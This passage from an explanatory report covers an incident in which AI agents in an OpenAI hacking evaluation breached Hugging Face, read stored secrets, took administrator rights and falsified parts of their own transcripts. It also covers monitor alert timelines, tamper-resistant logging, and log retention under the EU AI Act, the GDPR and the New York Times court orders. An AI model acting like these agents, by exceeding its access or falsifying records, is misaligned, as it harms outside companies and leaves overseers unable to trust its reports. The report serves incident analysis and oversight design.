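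A replay also cannot show what would have happened after a block or an alert. If auto-review had blocked an action, the agent would have tried something else, and the rest of the recorded run would no longer apply. If the monitor had paged someone, that person would still have had to decide to stop the evaluation, which the staff on call on 27 June did not do.

No outsider has verified the results. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. They do think the classifiers OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A better test would be to plant harmful behaviour in ordinary runs without warning the staff on call, and time how long they take to stop it. OpenAI plans regular automated tests of its controls, which could serve this purpose if they test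 the staff as well as the software.

### Thirty minutes to alert, thirty to decide

OpenAI now aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the decision fails closed. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

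Together, the two limits allow an hour between the monitor's finding and a pause. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, so the limits would have required a pause by 13:03. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37.

During the attack on Hugging Face, a pause after an hour would have come too late to prevent the first loss. The agents posted live credentials to their message board at 05:04 on 11 July, 26 minutes after the first leak. But they did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07, so a pause within the hour would have prevented that and everything after it. The 30-minute target starts only when the monitor finds something, so it doesn't help if the monitor waits for a run of several days to end.

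### What it took to read the logs

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. It had first tried commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands, and the guardrails could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

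Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's account of recovering about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 groups, from logs on an outside system that the agents had used. The company compared these actions with its own platform's logs.

Wijk and colleagues had far more to read. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and a copy of the message board containing over 70,000 messages and files. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used roughly $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

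People could not have done the reading themselves, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person who reads four words a second would need 156 hours to read one transcript of 3 million tokens (about 2.25 million words), and about 100 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of that length.

The researchers therefore left most of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so one did not say explicitly that a plainly deceptive act was malicious. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them on purpose. The researchers checked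 what they could by hand, but the agents had written well over a thousand pages.

An investigation also depends on who selects the logs. On the second visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. After the researchers pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, which brought the share to a little over 90%. The researchers did not discover that agents had tampered with some of the transcripts until they had this larger set.

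### Transcripts that were false in places

Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Neither report addresses the other's claim.

The two statements could both be true if OpenAI means only that nobody altered its stored logs. The researchers found no case in which an agent changed a transcript after the software had written it. Agents edited some logs within their reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. The false passages were already false when the software recorded them. An intact log would therefore still have misled a monitor that received those passages, and OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether its monitors received them.

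All the falsifications the researchers found were small and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out, because a good falsification is designed to be hard to find. A hash chain can't reveal entries of this kind.

The remedy is to record actions somewhere the agent can't reach, because an agent that has taken over the machine running the logging software can influence what it records. A network gateway outside that machine can log what leaves it, and the service at the other end can log what arrives. An investigator can then compare these logs with the transcript. If the transcript shows a harmless command and the gateway shows a large upload at the same moment, one of them is wrong. Hugging Face's own server logs were this kind of record, because they were made independently of OpenAI's transcripts.

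OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster of machines that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed or deleted messages, but they can't rule it out. Regular copies to a separate system, made from the day the board appeared, would have shown whether they had. That system would also need its own passwords, stored apart from the others, because the secrets that the agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

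## How long logs must be kept: the EU AI Act and the court order against OpenAI

Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because both companies still had their logs. The law partly determines how long operators keep logs. The European Union's AI Act will require operators of certain systems to keep them for at least six months, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long operators may keep personal data. In the United States, a court made OpenAI save conversations that its users had deleted.

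### Three articles on logging

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* divides these into AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed purposes, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

Take a recruitment agency whose agent ranks job applicants. Hiring is on the list, so three articles on logs will apply:

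1. Under Article 12, the agent must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. This is a duty of the provider, the company that puts the agent on the market.
2. Under Article 19, the provider must keep those logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
3. Under Article 26(6), the deployer (here the agency that uses the agent) has the same duty for the logs under its own control.

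Article 12 defines the log's contents mostly by purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after release, and help the deployer monitor its daily operation. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests that a log of the system's inputs and outputs can serve all three purposes. Engineers can use it to find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour, notice gradual drift in the results, and monitor the system in operation.

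The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. They needn't include inputs that produced no match, so an auditor could use them to look for false matches but not for missed faces.

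Other providers have to work out for themselves which events to log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Suppose a recruiter approves 200 of an agent's rejections in four minutes. An ordinary log would show when she approved each one, but not whether she opened any of the applications. Article 12 doesn't mention human reviewers outside the biometric case, so the paper's argument depends on an interpretation of the article's purposes that a regulator might not share.

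The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a minimum of six months, but the period must also suit the system's purpose. If the agency deletes every log after six months, it will have no log of a rejection on 1 March when the applicant complains on 1 October. Banks and other financial institutions instead keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires.

The condition about control matters when the provider hosts the agent, because the agency may then control no logs. It would need a contract that lets it see the provider's copy when an applicant complains. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* gives the same condition in Article 16, which lists the provider's duties.

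Article 12 doesn't require a tamper-evident log. It also sets no deadline for writing a record to disk, so a system that loses its last few entries in a crash could still comply.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It took effect on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

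Systems first sold before 2 December 2027, such as the recruitment agent, remain exempt from the duties after that date unless the provider significantly changes their design. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. An agent whose provider keeps changing its language model and tools may soon lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

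Engineers should eventually have two standards for building a suitable log. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is an international standard that covers logging capabilities and a common structure for the logged information. *prEN 18229-1*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, builds on the international work and links it to the Act, so that companies that follow it can be presumed to comply.

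Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and the European standard was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. The European standard is scheduled for 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 for 14 June 2027. If both meet these dates, providers will have less than six months to apply them before the first deadline.

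### Which agents fall outside

These articles don't require logs for the shop's refund agent, because handling refunds is not a high-risk purpose. The same goes for most coding agents, including those Elastic recorded on its developers' laptops. The articles would require logs for a bank's agent that decides whether a person is creditworthy, but not for one that summarises the bank's meetings.

An agent used for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk can still be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. An agent that converts CVs to a standard layout might qualify, but one that profiles the applicants would not. The provider has to document why it thinks the exemption applies, and authorities can ask for that assessment.

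The Act also excludes systems for purely scientific research, most testing before a product reaches the market, and military uses. A person who uses an agent privately is not a deployer. Article 12 would probably not have required OpenAI to keep logs of its hacking evaluation, even if the article had already applied.

### A duty to record, with few duties to wait

None of the three logging articles requires a check before the software delivers an output or acts. The recruitment agent could reject an applicant at once, as long as it recorded the relevant events. Article 26(5) also requires the deployer to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A background check would fit this duty, since the Act sets no fixed deadline for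 noticing the problem.

Under Article 14, the deployer of a remote biometric system generally may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The software can display the match immediately, but a guard, for example, would have to wait for that confirmation before stopping somebody at a door.

A ban that begins on 2 December 2026 comes closer to requiring output guardrails. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not market a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material unless the system has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this. The European Union lists output controls, content filters, refusal training and guardrails on prompts as examples.

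The provider can choose among these measures, so the ban doesn't make a blocking output check compulsory. But a provider whose check runs in the background would need another way to stop the material. It could use the check's reports for its separate duty to correct misuse.

### Keeping logs under the GDPR

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. Under Article 5, an operator may collect only the personal data it needs, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased, with exceptions for data that the operator must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The AI Act leaves these rules in place, and its Article 26(6) allows data protection law to override the six-month minimum.

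A legal duty to keep logs can justify keeping some personal data, but it doesn't automatically justify keeping every word of every conversation. The recruitment agency has to explain how each part of the log serves one of Article 12's purposes. The shop can't rely on Article 12, so it needs another reason, such as settling disputes over refunds. The rules may also change, because the EU was still negotiating separate amendments to the GDPR when White & Case wrote its summary.

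Suppose an applicant complains after five months that the agent ranked her low because of her foreign name. The agency can reduce the personal data in its logs in four ways, and each would affect the investigation differently.

The agency can use *separate stores*. One holds the event records, each under a random number, another holds the encrypted applications and answers, and a third links the numbers to names. Most employees need only the first. The investigator must get access to all three and join them correctly. If the agency has deleted the link, she can see thousands of rankings but can't tell which one belongs to the applicant. While the link exists, the numbered records the agency holds still count as personal data.

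*Redaction* replaces names and addresses with labels. If the software uses the same label for a person throughout a run, the investigator can still follow the sequence of events. In this case, however, the name is the evidence. Redaction also misses some details. If a detector finds 98% of them and each application contains ten, about 18% of applications will still contain at least one unredacted detail, assuming independent errors.

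The agency can store hashes in place of content, which lets it delete the text on request without breaking a hash chain. If the applicant has kept her application, the investigator can hash her copy and confirm that the agent received exactly that text. But there may be no other copy of the agent's written assessment. In that case, the investigator cannot recover the assessment from the hash, and running the model again may produce different words.

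*Fixed deletion dates* are the easiest measure to verify if backups follow the same schedule. If the agency deletes text after 30 days and event records after six months, an investigator who looks between those dates will find that the agent ranked the applicant 84th, but not what it read or wrote. A shorter period hinders investigations more when people are slow to notice the harm, as rejected applicants often are.

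For this agent, the text is worth keeping for the full six months because disputes are likely to depend on it. The shop could delete the text of most refund conversations much sooner and keep the amount, the approval and the payment receipt. Both should be able to exempt a run from deletion as soon as someone complains about it.

### The size of the store and the size of a leak

Storing the logs is cheap. An operator that has one million runs a day and keeps 200 kilobytes for each would store 200 gigabytes a day, or about 37 terabytes over 183 days. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, the full 37 terabytes would cost about $730 a month, or $2,200 with three copies. Searching and indexing the logs would add to this cost.

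If the event records take up 20 of the 200 kilobytes, the operator could keep them for six months and everything else for 30 days. The store would shrink to about 9 terabytes. This would save little money for a company of this size, but the number of runs with readable text would fall from 183 million to 30 million, so a thief who copied the store would get far less.

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys. The entries went back only to 6 January, so deleting logs after a month would not have prevented this exposure.

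According to Wiz, anyone who found the database could also have taken full control of it, so an intruder might have changed or deleted entries as well as read them. DeepSeek closed the database within an hour of Wiz's warning, but Wiz thought that others had probably found it too. The exposure began before Wiz noticed it, so strangers could have had access for longer than that hour.

The incident shows that a log can combine private conversations with the keys to other systems, so that one mistake exposes both, though it doesn't show how often logs leak. An operator should keep keys out of logs, since an investigator rarely needs the key itself to establish that an agent used it.

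### The order to save deleted conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying its articles to train models that could then reproduce them. Other news publishers brought similar claims. At the time, OpenAI normally removed a conversation from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting it, and the publishers worried that evidence was disappearing.

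On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting output logs until the court decided otherwise. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. It affected the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT, the Team version for small groups, and most use of OpenAI's API. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

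The publishers argued that deleted conversations could show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. They also suggested that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete the evidence. If so, the surviving logs would understate how often it reproduces articles. Suppose 1,000 of roughly a million conversations reproduce an article, and users delete 60% of those but only 30% of the others. The true rate is 0.1%, but the rate in the remaining conversations is 0.057%.

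OpenAI replied that the publishers had no evidence of such a pattern. It objected that the order broke its promises to users, conflicted with privacy rules, and would take a lot of engineering work. It also put the saved conversations in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections in late June.

The argument about bias was a good reason to save some deleted conversations, but a weaker reason to save all of them, because a random sample would have let the publishers test whether deletions were hiding copied articles. If the court had ordered OpenAI to keep one deleted conversation in 100, the other 99 would have stayed deleted, as users had asked. A sample would have been less useful, though, for finding every instance of copying.

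On 9 October 2025, Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to save deleted conversations. The change applied to conversations deleted after 26 September, about four and a half months after the duty began. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and to continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. An operator's software should be able to suspend deletion for selected accounts from the start. If it can suspend deletion only for everyone at once, a dispute about a few accounts affects every user.

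### Twenty million conversations

The publishers and OpenAI also disagreed about how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and give the publishers only the relevant conversations. On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details.

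OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case. By that figure, fewer than 2,000 were relevant, and the publishers' lawyers would be able to read almost 20 million others. But estimating how often a rare event happens requires a large sample. If one conversation in 10,000 reproduces an article, a sample of 20,000 would contain about two, too few for a reliable estimate. Twenty million would contain about 2,000, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 4% of its true value. Searching by keyword instead could have missed reworded passages, and the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's choice of keywords.

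Judge Wang also thought that conversations without copied articles could matter to OpenAI's defence. She thought that removing identifying details and applying the court's confidentiality rules gave enough protection. In December she refused to reconsider her order, and Judge Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026.

Removing names reduces the risk but can't eliminate it. If one in ten of the conversations contained an identifying detail and the software caught 99% of those, 20,000 conversations would still identify somebody. People also describe their jobs, illnesses and families, and a combination of such facts can identify a person even when no single one does.

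The sample came from conversations held between December 2022 and November 2024, so it included none that users started while the preservation order was in force. It also could not include conversations that OpenAI had permanently deleted before the order, and saving every deleted conversation from May 2025 onward could not recover them. An operator that wants unbiased evidence has to keep a sample from the beginning, and the GDPR would require it to justify keeping even that sample.

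### Calls to publish agents' records

In the New York Times case, the logs went to opposing lawyers under confidentiality rules. After the July 2026 breach, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for a law requiring companies to publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

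Publishing the records would let outsiders check a company's account without relying on the company to select the transcripts, a problem METR and Redwood's researchers faced. But the raw records of an attack contain working attack methods, stolen passwords and other people's data. The company would first have to fix the flaws, replace the passwords and redact the rest, and readers would then have to trust its redactions. An independent reviewer with access to the originals could check the redactions.

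Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". They must document serious incidents, report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its infrastructure. The article doesn't require them to publish the agent's trace.

The Next Web also points to a gap in the duties, which begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI says it never did so with the research model behind most of the attack. The gap may be narrower, because the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. If OpenAI had placed Sol on the EU market, it would have had to report any serious incident involving that model, though a report covering only Sol might still have omitted most of what happened.

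Authorities have other ways to obtain records. Fifteen US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and weeks later Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. In the EU, the Omnibus lets the AI Office order some operators to keep all the data and documents it considers necessary to assess their compliance. This power covers companies that provide both an AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, with some exceptions, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. An operator that ignores such an order can be fined, but logs deleted before the order arrives are still lost.
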